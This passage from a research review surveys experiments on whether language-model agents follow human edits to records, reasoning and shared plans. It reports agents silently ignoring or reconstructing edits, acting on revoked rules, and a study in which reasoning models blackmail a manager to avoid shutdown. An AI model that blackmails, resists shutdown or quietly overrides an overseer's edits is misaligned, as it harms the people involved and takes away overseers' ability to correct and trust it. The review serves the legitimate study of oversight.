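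However, the direction of the edit may not be the cause. The researchers corrected only records that the model had got wrong, and introduced errors only into records that it had got right, so the corrected cases were probably harder on average. A model that misread a student's answer when it filled in the checklist might well misread it again when it gave the grade. A fairer test would make both kinds of edit to the same questions, such as by planting an error in a correct record and then removing it. In practice, though, an overseer's corrections would also fall mostly on hard tasks, since agents make most of their mistakes there.

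### Remedies

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to get models to follow edits. The most effective took the final decision away from the model. In the grading task, the model passed its checklist to a program, which counted the true items, instead of giving a grade itself. After an edit, it only had to pass on the edited checklist. Across eight models, this method left a gap of less than 3 points in most cases. The main exceptions were small models on the grading task, where Gemma-2 2B kept a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B a gap of 18, apparently because they had trouble writing the request to the program.

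The paper gives conflicting figures for the gap without the program, so the size of the improvement is unclear. For Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, the gap is 41 points in the main results and 63 in the discussion of the remedy. With the program, the gap was close to zero.

The remedy also lowered average accuracy on three of the four tasks, from 49% to 28% on table checking, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on code tracing. Badly written requests to the program may explain some of the drop. Another likely reason is that the program carries out a faulty record exactly as written, whereas a model that also uses the question can sometimes reach the right answer despite the record. A system that reliably follows a person's edits to a record will also follow any mistakes that agents make in it.

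This remedy is a small version of an enforced plan. Like an enforced plan, it suits edits that change the order of tasks or who does them, but not edits to a task's wording.

The researchers also tried stronger instructions, which warned the model that someone might have altered the record and told it to trust the record over the original material if the two conflicted. The strongest version, which described the record as "the ultimate truth", raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Llama-3.1 8B's score moved in the opposite direction on both tasks, falling from 0.27 to 0.17 on grading and rising from 0.26 to 0.35 on fact-checking.

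Some larger models gained more on fact-checking. Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. But Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01, and its accuracy dropped from 40% to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would give about 50% accuracy, so this model had probably stopped answering in a form the scoring software could read. Clear instructions may well help capable models, but developers would have to test them on each model and task.

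The third remedy was further training. The researchers showed two models pairs of responses to an edited record and trained them to prefer the response that followed the edit over the one that stuck to the original answer. This raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.73 on grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code tracing. On fact-checking, F_Strong barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.29, although accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93. The gap between F_ID and F_Strong on that task widened from 41 to 64 points. Someone who checked only whether the model's verdicts matched its checklists would have thought the training had worked very well.

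### Failed calculation or bypass

Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational", meaning that the models take the edited record into account but often fail to work out the answer that follows from it. They also argue that on code tasks, capable models bypass the trace and compute the output directly from the source code. These two explanations have very different consequences for human editing.

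If failed calculation is the main problem, agents accept a person's edit but carry it out badly. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, and software can do some of the calculation. If bypass is the main problem, agents decide what to do using a source other than the record, and more capable agents will be harder to steer by editing the record because they can do more without it. The overseer would then have to change the other source as well, or have software act directly on the record.

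The results with the external program do not show which explanation is right, because passing the record to a program would close the gap under either one. The program does the calculation instead of the model, and it also prevents the model from giving its own answer.

The differences between large and small models are more informative. On grading, the gap is generally smaller in larger models, as expected if models have trouble counting the true items. On code tracing, the gap grows from 13 points in the smallest Qwen model to 58 in the largest. A model that can trace whole programs can surely double 7, so failed calculation probably doesn't explain most of its errors. Failed calculation may therefore explain much of the gap on grading, while much of the gap on code tracing may come from models bypassing their written steps.

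The wrong answers would be better evidence. In the doubling example, a model that answers 8 after the edit has kept its original answer, while one that answers 13 has probably made an arithmetic error. Counting the two kinds of error would show how common bypass is, at least on grading and code tracing, which have more than two possible answers.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers more text to edit. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they changed the end of the model's reasoning so that it supported a different option, then checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion.

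The model QwQ followed the edited conclusion only 20% of the time on hard science questions and 13% on simpler factual ones, averaged over several versions of the test. R1-32B, a model of the same size built on the same base model, followed it 41% and 82% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is their training. QwQ had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, while R1-32B had learned by imitating the output of a stronger model. OR1, which is R1-32B after additional reinforcement learning, followed the edited conclusion less often than R1-32B did, at 30% and 50%.

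In *RFEval*, a larger study, Han, Lee and Do (2026) found a similar effect of reinforcement learning. They inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's train of thought and let the model continue. To pass, a model's reasoning and answer had to be consistent both with and without the insertion, and the insertion had to change either the reasoning or the answer. A model could reject the flawed reasoning and still count as consistent if it pointed out what was wrong with it. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary training on examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another.

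Han and colleagues suggest that this happens because the reward depends mainly on the final answer and the format, so a model that recovers from a bad step gets the same reward whether or not it mentions it. Developers of AI agents also use reinforcement learning heavily, so newer agents may be harder to redirect by editing their written steps than the models in these experiments. This is an extrapolation, because both model families compared here have only about 7 billion parameters.

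Across the 12 models and 7,186 problems in the main study, 49.7% of cases failed the test. Models did worst on code and mathematics, with average pass rates of 24% and 28%, compared with 70% on legal questions. One common failure was a silent correction, in which the model's answer departed from the reasoning before it without explanation. An overseer who read such a text would misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

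*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) treats recovery from a bad step as a form of robustness, but a model can recover from a person's deliberate edit in the same way. Openly rejecting the edit would be better than silently ignoring it, but an agent that announces it is restoring a deleted task is still not corrigible, even though people can see what it is doing.

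The experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that the form of an edit matters. On the hard science questions, R1-32B followed a new conclusion 17% of the time when the researchers simply asserted it and 43% of the time when they supplied an argument for it. This supports the advice to attach a reason to an edit, although a smaller model, R1-8B, followed bare assertions more often than conclusions backed by an argument.

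When R1-32B had to answer without further explanation, the two figures rose to 40% and 63%. Explaining further evidently gave the model a chance to return to its own answer. An agent that reasons at length between reading a plan and acting on it has many such chances.

Third, the researchers inserted steps earlier in the reasoning that relabeled the answer options. QwQ handled a step consistently if it either adopted the step or openly corrected it. It did so for 69% of the steps phrased as second thoughts about what came before, but for only 40% of those that read as an ordinary next step. A person who edits a plan might therefore do better to mark the change as a revision than to replace the text without comment, although the study didn't test plans.

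### Removed content that returns

The experiments so far changed or added text, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) also studied the effect of removing it. In its fictional scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Four open reasoning models sometimes responded by blackmailing him. For each model, the researchers took 20 trains of thought that had led to blackmail, removed sentences one at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times.

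A removed idea often reappeared later in the model's written steps, so the researchers removed it each time and counted how many attempts it took to keep it out. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the models' decisions. Statements of the plan, such as a proposal to email the manager a threat, were harder to keep out, and removing them changed the decisions more.

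This is reconstruction within a single train of thought. If agents treat a shared plan the same way, the most important steps will be the hardest for an overseer to remove. When an overseer deletes a step and the outcome stays the same, it will also be hard to tell whether the step was unimportant or the agent put it back.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports similar behaviour in an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When Khanzadeh reversed the first step of the agent's reasoning, the agent often detected the contradiction later and returned to its original conclusion. Its answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. These figures are weak evidence because the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall result on 30 trains of thought. The percentages cannot all come from those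 30, since a rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases and 92% at least 12, together more than 30.

Macar and colleagues also added sentences that might discourage the blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or suggesting an alternative. Sentences handwritten by the researchers made little difference to how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Yet in the text immediately around the insertion, the plan shifted about equally often, in 65% of cases with handwritten sentences and 67% with the model's own. An overseer who read only the next few lines could easily conclude that a handwritten edit had worked when it hadn't.

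A person's edits to a shared plan are also handwritten, but they reach an agent differently. In these experiments, the researchers placed the new text inside the model's own output, where an unfamiliar sentence seems out of place. An agent reads a shared plan from a file or a message, and may treat it as an instruction. Han and colleagues encountered this difference when they tried to test commercial models, whose developers make it difficult to edit the reasoning directly. They supplied the flawed reasoning through the conversation instead, and the models often thought the user had written it.

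Agents might follow a person's edit more readily for this reason, but none of these experiments tested that. Nobody in them edited a record because they wanted a different result, and no second agent could overwrite the edit. The models also answered soon after the edited text, whereas an agent may not reach an edited step in a plan until hours later.

Deleting an instruction can also fail to remove its effect, because text that the model wrote under the instruction's influence remains. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. In cases where the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they removed the hint but kept the first part of the model's reasoning. The more of this reasoning they kept, the more often the model still reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual,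 with no single sentence responsible.

In the online shop, task 14 was to remove the old payment folder, so an agent might have written a note that new code should not depend on that folder. If a person then deleted the task, the note could still lead agents towards removing the folder, and a search of the record for "task 14" would not find the note because it doesn't mention the task.

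## Experiments that change the plan of a working agent

In the experiments on written reasoning, the model answered soon after the edited text. An agent fixing a software bug may take dozens of actions after it reads its plan, and any error message can lead it to depart from that plan. Researchers have therefore followed agents through whole tasks to see how closely they keep to a plan and what they do when it changes.

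Most of these experiments involve a single agent, and in most the plan was set before the run began. An agent that starts with an edited plan has never seen the earlier version, so it can't work from an outdated copy or restore a deleted step from its own notes. If it performs the deleted step anyway, the step must have come from the task itself or from habits learned in training.

### Scoring a run against a plan

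In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold in which a model tries to fix real bugs reported on GitHub. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-step plan: inspect the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch by testing it. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives: no plan, a plan without the reproduction step, one without the validation step, two with extra steps, one with a different order, and the standard plan repeated every five actions. They used GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the best current models.

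Each run received three scores. Coverage is the share of the plan's steps that the agent performed at least once. Order is the share of steps that the agent first performed in the planned sequence. Fidelity is the number of steps in the plan divided by the number of different kinds of work that appear in either the plan or the run, so it falls below 1 if the agent also did kinds of work that the plan did not mention.

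One of their example runs shows how this works. The agent wrote and ran a test for the bug in actions 1 to 4, and only then looked through the code, in actions 5 to 7. It first tried to edit the code at action 8 and first tested its patch at action 10. It performed all four steps, so its coverage is 1. Listed in the plan's order, the steps first appear at actions 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in that list is 1, 8, 10, which has three members, so the order score is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, its fidelity is 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, or

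(1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91.

In another example, the agent went straight from inspecting the code to patching it, and then submitted the patch. Its coverage and order scores are both 2/4, because a skipped step lowers coverage and also cannot be in the right place. The overall score is about 0.63.

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most of Devstral-small's runs still went through the four standard steps in order, with some other work in between. Its near-perfect coverage under the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that it was following the plan.

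The number of runs also limits what can be concluded from small differences. The total suggests that each model attempted each of the 528 problems three times with the standard plan and once with each alternative. Which problems the agents solved differed significantly across the three runs with the standard plan, although nothing had changed between them. When Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the problems with stable results, the compliance scores hardly changed.

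### Deleting a step

After the researchers deleted the reproduction step from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still performed it in many runs, but less consistently than when they had no plan, so the shortened plan apparently had some influence on them. The evidence is clearer for Devstral-small, because GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction under the standard plan too, especially on easy problems.

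The fidelity scores indicate only roughly how often the deleted step returned. A run that adds one kind of work to a three-step plan scores 3/4, and a run that adds two scores 3/5. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.75 and Devstral-small about 0.55. But running the project's existing tests also counts as an addition, and both models often did that without being asked.

The two DeepSeek models had much higher fidelity scores after the same deletion, at 0.95 or above. These scores are not evidence that the models obeyed the deletion, because the models usually skipped reproduction even when they had no plan.

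In 349 of its runs with this plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format, which caused repeated errors and ended the run. An agent that crashes early also omits the deleted step, so this was a second way for DeepSeek-R1 to appear obedient. Anyone measuring the effect of a deletion therefore has to check that the agent did the rest of the work.

The results of deleting the validation step from the plan are less favourable to DeepSeek-V3 than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe its fidelity after this deletion as high, consistent with its habit of skipping validation. Its fidelity averaged 0.87 on problems it solved and 0.84 on the others. If no run added more than one kind of work, those averages mean that between half and two-thirds of the runs included something outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added anything in the other settings, so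 the added work was probably validation.

These deletions were also weak instructions. The agent's plan did not mention reproducing the bug, but nothing told the agent not to do it. An experienced programmer with the same plan might well write a test for the bug without thinking of it as disobedience. The experiment shows that leaving a step out of a plan is a poor way to prevent it, but it does not show whether the same models would have obeyed an explicit ban.

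Deleting a step also had side effects. Success fell for all four models, and Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan generally did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini's success fell sharply without the validation step, which it normally uses to catch bad patches before submitting them. An overseer who deletes a step could therefore make the agents' work worse without reliably stopping them from doing that step.

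### Moving and adding steps

The reordered plan put patching the code before writing the reproduction test, but Devstral-small kept its own order. On the problems it solved, its order score was 0.75, which is the score for a run that covers every step in the standard order. In such a run, the new plan's four steps first appear in positions 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the longest rising sequence contains three of the four steps.

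DeepSeek-V3 often went directly from inspecting the code to patching it, as the new plan required. But it did the same with no plan, so this is another case in which it may have been following either the plan or its habit. The labelling makes it harder to tell which. Liu and colleagues normally label a new test as reproduction if it comes before the first patch and as validation if it comes after, so an agent that postponed its reproduction test as instructed would appear to have skipped it.

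Adding a step at the end worked better. One plan added a fifth step to the standard four, asking the agent to summarise its changes before submitting them. A run without a summary could cover at most four of the five steps, for a score of 0.8. Devstral-small averaged 0.99 on the problems it solved and 0.94 on the others, so it must have written a summary in at least 95% of the solved cases and 70% of the rest. This is probably the best evidence in the study that an agent did something because the plan asked for it, although a coding model may sometimes summarise its work unprompted.

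Devstral-small thus did the work that the researchers added to its plan and kept doing the work that they deleted. An agent would behave this way if it carried out any step that either its plan or its training called for.

Adding steps early in the run was riskier. Another plan had the agent run the project's existing tests before inspecting the code, and again at the end. GPT-5 mini ran them first, while Devstral-small inspected the code first. Both models already ran existing tests without being told to, and their success rates hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 did not normally run them, and it solved fewer problems with the new plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output distracted it from the bug and led it to work on the test environment. A person who adds a sensible check to the start of a task could cause the same problem.

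Even a harmless addition to a plan can disrupt a fragile agent. When the plan included a summary, DeepSeek-R1 made malformed tool calls in 413 runs, even though the summary came last and was irrelevant to the repair.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

One might expect agents to follow their own plans more closely. In the advisory runs of Oota and colleagues, models worked with their own plans in context. A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept if every step that called for an action appeared in the log in the declared order. In one task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It tried one countertop, found the mug on another, and then completed the steps in order, so the checker counted the plan as kept.

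In most runs, the agents did not keep to the declared order. Depending on the model, they kept to it in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 12% to 25% on software bugs, and 28% to 45% on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web. They did better on WebArena, another web-browsing benchmark, at 42% to 68%.

Longer plans survive less often partly because they have more steps that can go wrong, and the checker fails a run if a single step is missing or out of place. Suppose an agent keeps each step in place with a probability of 82%, independently of the others. It would preserve 37% to 45% of plans with four or five steps, close to the 37% to 50% that Oota and colleagues observed on ALFWorld. It would preserve 25% to 30% of plans with six or seven steps, but they observed only 5% to 21%. Agents therefore seem to become less reliable at each step as plans get longer, or else longer plans belong to harder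 tasks.

Plans that divide a goal into subgoals fared worst on ALFWorld, where the three models preserved between 1% and 11% of them. These plans resemble a collective's shared plan more than a short list does. They were about twice as long as the simple step-by-step plans, which may explain much of the difference.

These percentages depend on a judgement that people find difficult. When two people independently assessed 100 ALFWorld runs, they agreed on whether the agent had kept to its plan in only 71% of them, which is about a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The checker agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Agents probably do often depart from their own plans, but a different reasonable reading of "keeping to the plan" could change the percentages considerably.

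### Enforcing the plan in software

Oota and colleagues enforced declared plans with four kinds of programs, called executors. The first follows a fixed plan. The second runs a step, then lets the model revise the remaining steps based on the result. The third divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. The fourth has the model write as many as four alternative plans, tries each from a fresh start, and uses a model to judge which attempt went best.

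The table gives the share of ALFWorld tasks that agents completed under each arrangement.

| Use of the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44% | 54% | 11% |
| Advisory plan in context | 48% | 54% | 15% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Enforced, with later steps revised as work proceeds | 63% | 66% | 55% |
| Enforced division into subgoals | 84% | 71% | 60% |
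| Several plans tried, best attempt chosen | 92% | 80% | 50% |

The headline result, DeepSeek-V4's rise from 48% to 92%, came from the executor that tries several plans. That executor is a poor model for a shared plan that a person edits, because an agent working on a company's live database cannot reset its environment and try again. The fixed-plan executor, the closest equivalent to enforcing a person's plan as written, raised DeepSeek-V4 only to 56%.

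Extra attempts do not explain the whole gain. When DeepSeek-V4 made three separate attempts without a plan and the same kind of judge chose between them, it completed 53% of the tasks. At least one of the three attempts succeeded in 60% of tasks. The alternative plans therefore seem to have led to better attempts.

Oota and colleagues measured how faithfully agents followed their plans in the advisory runs, but did not measure the executors in the same way. They treat the order of steps as correct by construction because the program hands out the steps itself. That is reasonable within limits, but it leaves no measured figures for enforced plans to compare with the advisory ones.

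Agents may also fail to finish a plan that software enforces. On ALFWorld, the fixed-plan executor completed the whole plan in 54% to 73% of tasks within its limit of 24 actions. On software bugs, DeepSeek-V4's fixed plans had 4.8 steps on average. The agent completed an average of 1.4 steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks. If a person adds a safety check to the end of an enforced plan, the software can stop agents from skipping ahead, but they may run out of time before they reach the check.

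A developer may also design an executor to relax its control when a step fails. *RunAgent* (2026) is a system of specialised models that carries out a written plan one step at a time. For each step, a model decides whether to use a language model, Python code or an existing tool. Whoever writes the plan can override that choice by starting the step with "LLM:", "PYTHON:" or "TOOL:". If a step fails more than a set number of times, however, RunAgent falls back on a language model's response so that it can finish the plan, which leaves it with the least control over how agents do the most troublesome steps.

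RunAgent also checks the result of each step against constraints that a model derives from the task at the start. This could catch a careless mistake, but it might hinder an overseer whose edit departs from the original request. In the online shop, a constraint such as "no code from the old payment system remains" would conflict with the person's decision to keep the old module. The person would also have to change the task description before the system derived its constraints.

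### Fading plans and reminders

Agents may depart from an advisory plan because it influences them less as other text accumulates. If so, software could repeat the plan. Liu and colleagues tried this by reinserting the standard plan every five actions. With the reminders, DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, while the other three models' compliance stayed about the same. All four solved more problems. According to Liu and colleagues, the reminders kept agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated directories.

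Reminders could also deliver an overseer's edits. If the software puts the current plan in each reminder, an edit reaches the agent within five actions, even in the middle of a long task. Liu and colleagues repeated an unchanged plan, so they did not test whether agents follow a reminder that differs from the plan they read earlier.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for signs that a plan's effect fades inside the model. They asked an agent on ALFWorld to write a plan before its second action, then let it carry on. Afterwards, they replayed the same actions and observations to the model, leaving out the request for a plan and the agent's reply. At each point where the agent chose an action, they compared the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) between the two versions. A larger difference meant that the plan's presence affected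 the model's computation more at that point.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, a 4.1-fold drop. A smaller Llama model showed a 5.6-fold drop. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the difference grew during the run and reached about 0.13. That comparison was exploratory, with only 15 tasks and longer runs, but it shows that the difference does not fade rapidly in every language model.

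Mehta and Datta stress that a smaller difference does not mean the model has forgotten the plan. The two versions differ in length and structure as well as content. From the second action onwards, the version without the plan also contains the agent's earlier thoughts and actions, which the plan shaped and which may repeat parts of it. The difference could shrink because both versions then contain some of the plan's content.

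If so, an agent's own messages could keep the old plan in effect after a person edits it, much as a model's reasoning preserved the effect of a removed hint. Sending a correction as a new message might work better than silently changing text that the agent read long ago. The Llama results offer some indirect support for this, since the plan made the most difference immediately after it appeared.

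The experiment did not show that fading makes agents leave their plans. An AI judge found that the agent departed from its plan in 31 runs. In 74% of these runs, the difference in hidden states had fallen below 0.05 before the first departure, by about four steps on average. But the difference fell quickly in Llama runs generally, so it would often have been low before any event later in the run.

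Mehta and Datta then tested what happens when software trims an agent's context to save space, as it must in long projects. With its full history, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs on ALFWorld. When the software kept only the basic instructions and the four most recent messages, success fell to 22.0%. Pinning the plan in the context did not help, and success was 20.7%. A version that added reminders of the plan whenever a detector fired reached 24.7%.

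The gap between trimming with and without the pinned plan is only two runs out of 150. The researchers did not keep the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate margins of error. The amount of text also differed between conditions. Still, the large loss from trimming makes sense, because an agent that knows it must put a clean mug in the coffee machine also needs to remember where it saw the mug and whether it has washed it.

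In a further test on 30 tasks, Mehta and Datta found no benefit from repeatedly putting the plan back into the context. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results, perhaps because the tasks were so different. Fixing a bug produces long files and error messages that can bury a plan, and the plan Liu and colleagues repeated was a general method that was often useful. A household plan names particular objects and places, and it becomes less useful as the agent completes the steps or discovers that an object is somewhere else. Reminders of the plan are therefore worth trying in long coding projects, but pinning the plan alone will not preserve the status of the work and the findings so far, which an agent also needs to carry out an edit.

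### Revising work during a run

A change made during a run lasts only if the agent's later decisions don't undo it. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied revisions to work already queued. The agent in the study writes a short program that makes a series of tool calls. While the program is running, a reviewing model can let it continue, change the inputs to the next call, or replace the rest of the program. The reviewer is part of the agent, so the corrections don't come from a person. But a replacement goes directly into the code that runs next, so the setting is a useful test of how long a successful edit lasts.

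In two failed runs of a file-sorting task, the reviewer replaced the rest of the program 71 times in one and 62 times in the other. Ning and colleagues restored the files and history as they were at each replacement, then let that replacement run without further revision. The replacements achieved the goal in 49 of the 71 cases and 46 of the 62. Both runs had therefore produced many workable solutions, but the reviewer kept replacing them before they could finish.

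The wider results are a reason not to block every revision that agents make to a person's edit. Across 23 runs in which the reviewer replaced the program at least once, keeping the first replacement and blocking later ones reduced the number of successes from 14 to 11 and turned no failed run into a success. A milder rule, which protected each replacement for five tool calls, led to one fewer success across 20 tasks. The first repair was often incomplete, and later revisions completed it.

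A person's edit may deserve more protection than a model's first attempt, because it can rest on information that no tool result would reveal. The agents in the online shop could examine every file and still not discover that the accountants need the old payment module. Software could lock the decision to keep that module while leaving the agents free to revise how they do the rest of the work. None of these experiments tested such a lock.

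The replay method would also suit comparing runs with and without a human edit. An experimenter could continue both runs from the same saved state, so that everything before the edit was identical. For a group of agents, the saved state would have to include the shared files, each agent's context, and any undelivered messages.

### Good judgement and disobedience

Liu and colleagues conclude that "strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial", and some of their cases support this. Without a plan, each model solved some problems that it had failed to solve with the standard plan. After the researchers excluded problems with unstable results, between 4 and 16 of these remained per model. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug and then keep changing the patch to satisfy it. Without the instruction to write the test,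 the model went straight to a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the solution in training, but abandoning a faulty test would also be sensible for a programmer.

People are not always good judges of a plan either, and a model's ratings give some idea of how hard plans are to judge. Oota and colleagues had a small model rate ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, using only the goal, the available tools and the plan itself. The ratings barely predicted success, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. The model rated most plans highly, which makes a strong correlation less likely, and a knowledgeable person might do better. Even so, an agent that has seen the results of its first few actions may know things that no one could have told from the plan, and an overseer who insists that it follow every step would lose the benefit of that knowledge.

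These benchmarks score every run against the original task, even when the researchers have changed the plan, so they cannot show an overseer which departures from the plan are helpful and which are harmful. An agent that performs a deleted step and fixes the bug gets full marks. But when a person deletes the task of removing the old module because the accountants still need it, the edit changes what counts as success. An agent that removes the module anyway has failed, however well the new payment system works. Developers who train agents only on these benchmark scores would reward them for treating the plan as optional.

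Whether an agent's departure from a step is acceptable depends largely on why the step is in the plan. Many steps, such as "inspect the code before patching it", are only suggestions about how to reach a goal that the person and the agent share. An agent that gets the same result by another method does not weaken oversight. Other steps record the person's decision about what the result should be, or about a risk they do not want to take. An agent that overrides one of these decisions replaces the person's judgement with its own, even if its reasons are good.

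Agents cannot always tell whether an entry is binding or advice. The plans in these experiments didn't label entries either way, and the agents had no overseer to ask. People could mark some entries as binding, explain them, and have software enforce them where it can. Agents could treat the rest as advice. If a binding entry kept an agent from finishing its work, the agent could stop and report the conflict. This would take time, and it would work only if overseers used the binding label sparingly, because agents that had to ask about every change of method would be of little use.

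The case for allowing departures from the plan is also stronger for an agent working alone. If it patches the code before writing a test, it can write the test later, and nobody else has relied on the order. In a collective, another agent may have started work that depends on the planned order. Suppose one agent in the shop converts the customer database early, before a second agent has copied the refund records from it. The conversion may be correct, and doing it early may be sensible given what the first agent knows, but the second agent will find the records missing or in a format it does not expect.

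## Experiments on several agents that share a record

No published experiment seems to have directly tested oversight through a shared plan. In such a test, several agents would work from one list while a person changed it, and researchers would compare the results with similar runs in which nobody changed the list. The closest experiments each leave out an important part of this test.

Among studies in which people make the edits, *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) comes closest to an experiment on a shared record. Its participants edited the messages of a team of agents and compared the new run with the old one. One participant saw that the agents kept failing to find information on the web and changed their plan so that they would write code instead. But the participants edited messages rather than a list that every agent reads, and comparing one new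 run with one old run is not enough to measure the effect of an edit.

Three other studies have no human editor. One changes a group's goal during a run, but each agent keeps a private plan. In another, agents share a memory that contains an old rule and its replacement, but the rule changes before they start. In the third, agents share a task queue and a log of findings that change throughout the run, but the agents make all the changes themselves, and the study has no matching runs without those changes.

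### A new goal that only one agent hears about

Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026), in *When the Plan Changes*, simulated three agents with tasks such as repairing equipment and delivering supplies. A few turns into the run, the goal changed from repair to delivery. In the simplest version, only one agent received notice. It had to update its own plan and tell the other two, because each agent had a delivery to make and could not see the others' plans.

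Most of the agents in these simulations were simple scripts. One script acknowledged the notice but went on with the repairs. Another updated its own plan but didn't tell the other agents, which went on with their own plans. Neither script completed any of its six runs. A script that acknowledged the change, adopted it and passed it on completed four of six runs within 18 turns, and all six when it had 36 turns.

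The results from Kim and colleagues show that an overseer can't diagnose a failed edit from the outcome and the acknowledgements alone. In two of their constructed runs, one agent acknowledged the change and the group finished none of the required work. In the first, the agent that had acknowledged the change went back to the old work. In the second, an agent that had not been told about the change did the old work. Sending the notice to every agent might fix the second problem but not the first. The researchers programmed these failures, so the results do not show how often language models would fail in the same ways.

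The researchers also ran all three agents on a small Qwen model. The agent that received the notice never adopted the new goal, and the news did not reach the other two. This is weak evidence, because the model also failed to complete the work when the goal stayed the same, and its three repeat runs were identical. In a separate, more revealing check, the researchers told the model to acknowledge a notice, adopt it and forward it, in that order, but it acknowledged the notice three times. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for single assistants, similarly found that models could recognise a memory as outdated without acting on the new information.

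In a further test with one language-model agent and two scripted colleagues, software made the agent send the change to both colleagues before doing its own work. The group finished in all four test cases with this rule, in one of four without it, and in none of four with a general reminder to coordinate. In one case without the rule, the agent sent its first message a turn earlier than with it, but one colleague never received the news. An overseer should check that an edit has reached every agent that needs it, not just how soon the first message was sent. Four cases are too few to estimate how much such a rule would help elsewhere.

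### An old rule beside its replacement

Agents that read the same record can still act on the wrong part of it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studied memory systems that mark an outdated record as revoked but keep it in storage. In one scenario, an old rule allowed a software release with one reviewer's approval, and a newer rule withdrew that permission.

Three agents searched the same memory, each with its own question. An executor decided what to do and recorded its decision. A reviewer judged which action the rules required, without being shown the executor's proposal, and a planner considered the next, related request. The memory system returned the text of both rules to each agent, but not the mark showing that one had been revoked. The researchers tested nine models in nine scenarios, with ten runs for each combination, for a total of 810.

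Each of the three agents took the forbidden action, which the old rule had allowed, in about 44% of runs. When the executor did so, the reviewer agreed 96% of the time. The reviewer had reached its answer separately, but from the same memory, so it was a poor check on the executor. When software hid revoked records from all three agents, none took the forbidden action in 810 runs.

Telling agents to disregard outdated facts was much less effective than hiding the old record. In tests of single agents on two memory systems, it reduced the rate of forbidden actions only from 43% to 37%, because the agents could not reliably tell which rule was outdated. For the same reason, overseers who add a new rule to a shared plan should remove the old one or clearly mark it as outdated in the text that agents receive, not only on their own screen.

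Removing the old rule may not be enough if agents have already acted on it. Shen and colleagues took runs in which a first agent had followed the old rule. They saved that agent's decision to the memory as a current record and hid the old rule from later agents, so the memory contained the new rule and a recent decision that contradicted it. The next three agents, running one after another, still took the forbidden action in 72%, 80% and 83% of 356 runs, respectively.

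The effect was much smaller when the memory system processed the notes in its usual way. It kept only 22 of 358 notes as current records, and the rates over the three steps were 8%, 8% and 13%. An old instruction therefore returns more easily when the system keeps more of the agents' notes.

Other entries may depend on the one that changed. *TRACE* (2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent stops work on a family's travel plans after arranging a pickup at their hotel. Meanwhile, the hotel cancels and another agent books a different one. When the first agent resumes, its itinerary has the wrong hotel and pickup point. Correcting the hotel in the shared record would not correct the pickup, and the first agent could put the old details of both back from its own notes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that corrupt or outdated records can pass from one agent to another through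 shared memory.

### How often agents disregard instructions

Failure analyses cover more systems than these experiments, but they are less specific about edits. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Human experts read about 150 runs and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. They refined the definitions until agreement between separate readers reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled a larger set of runs. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

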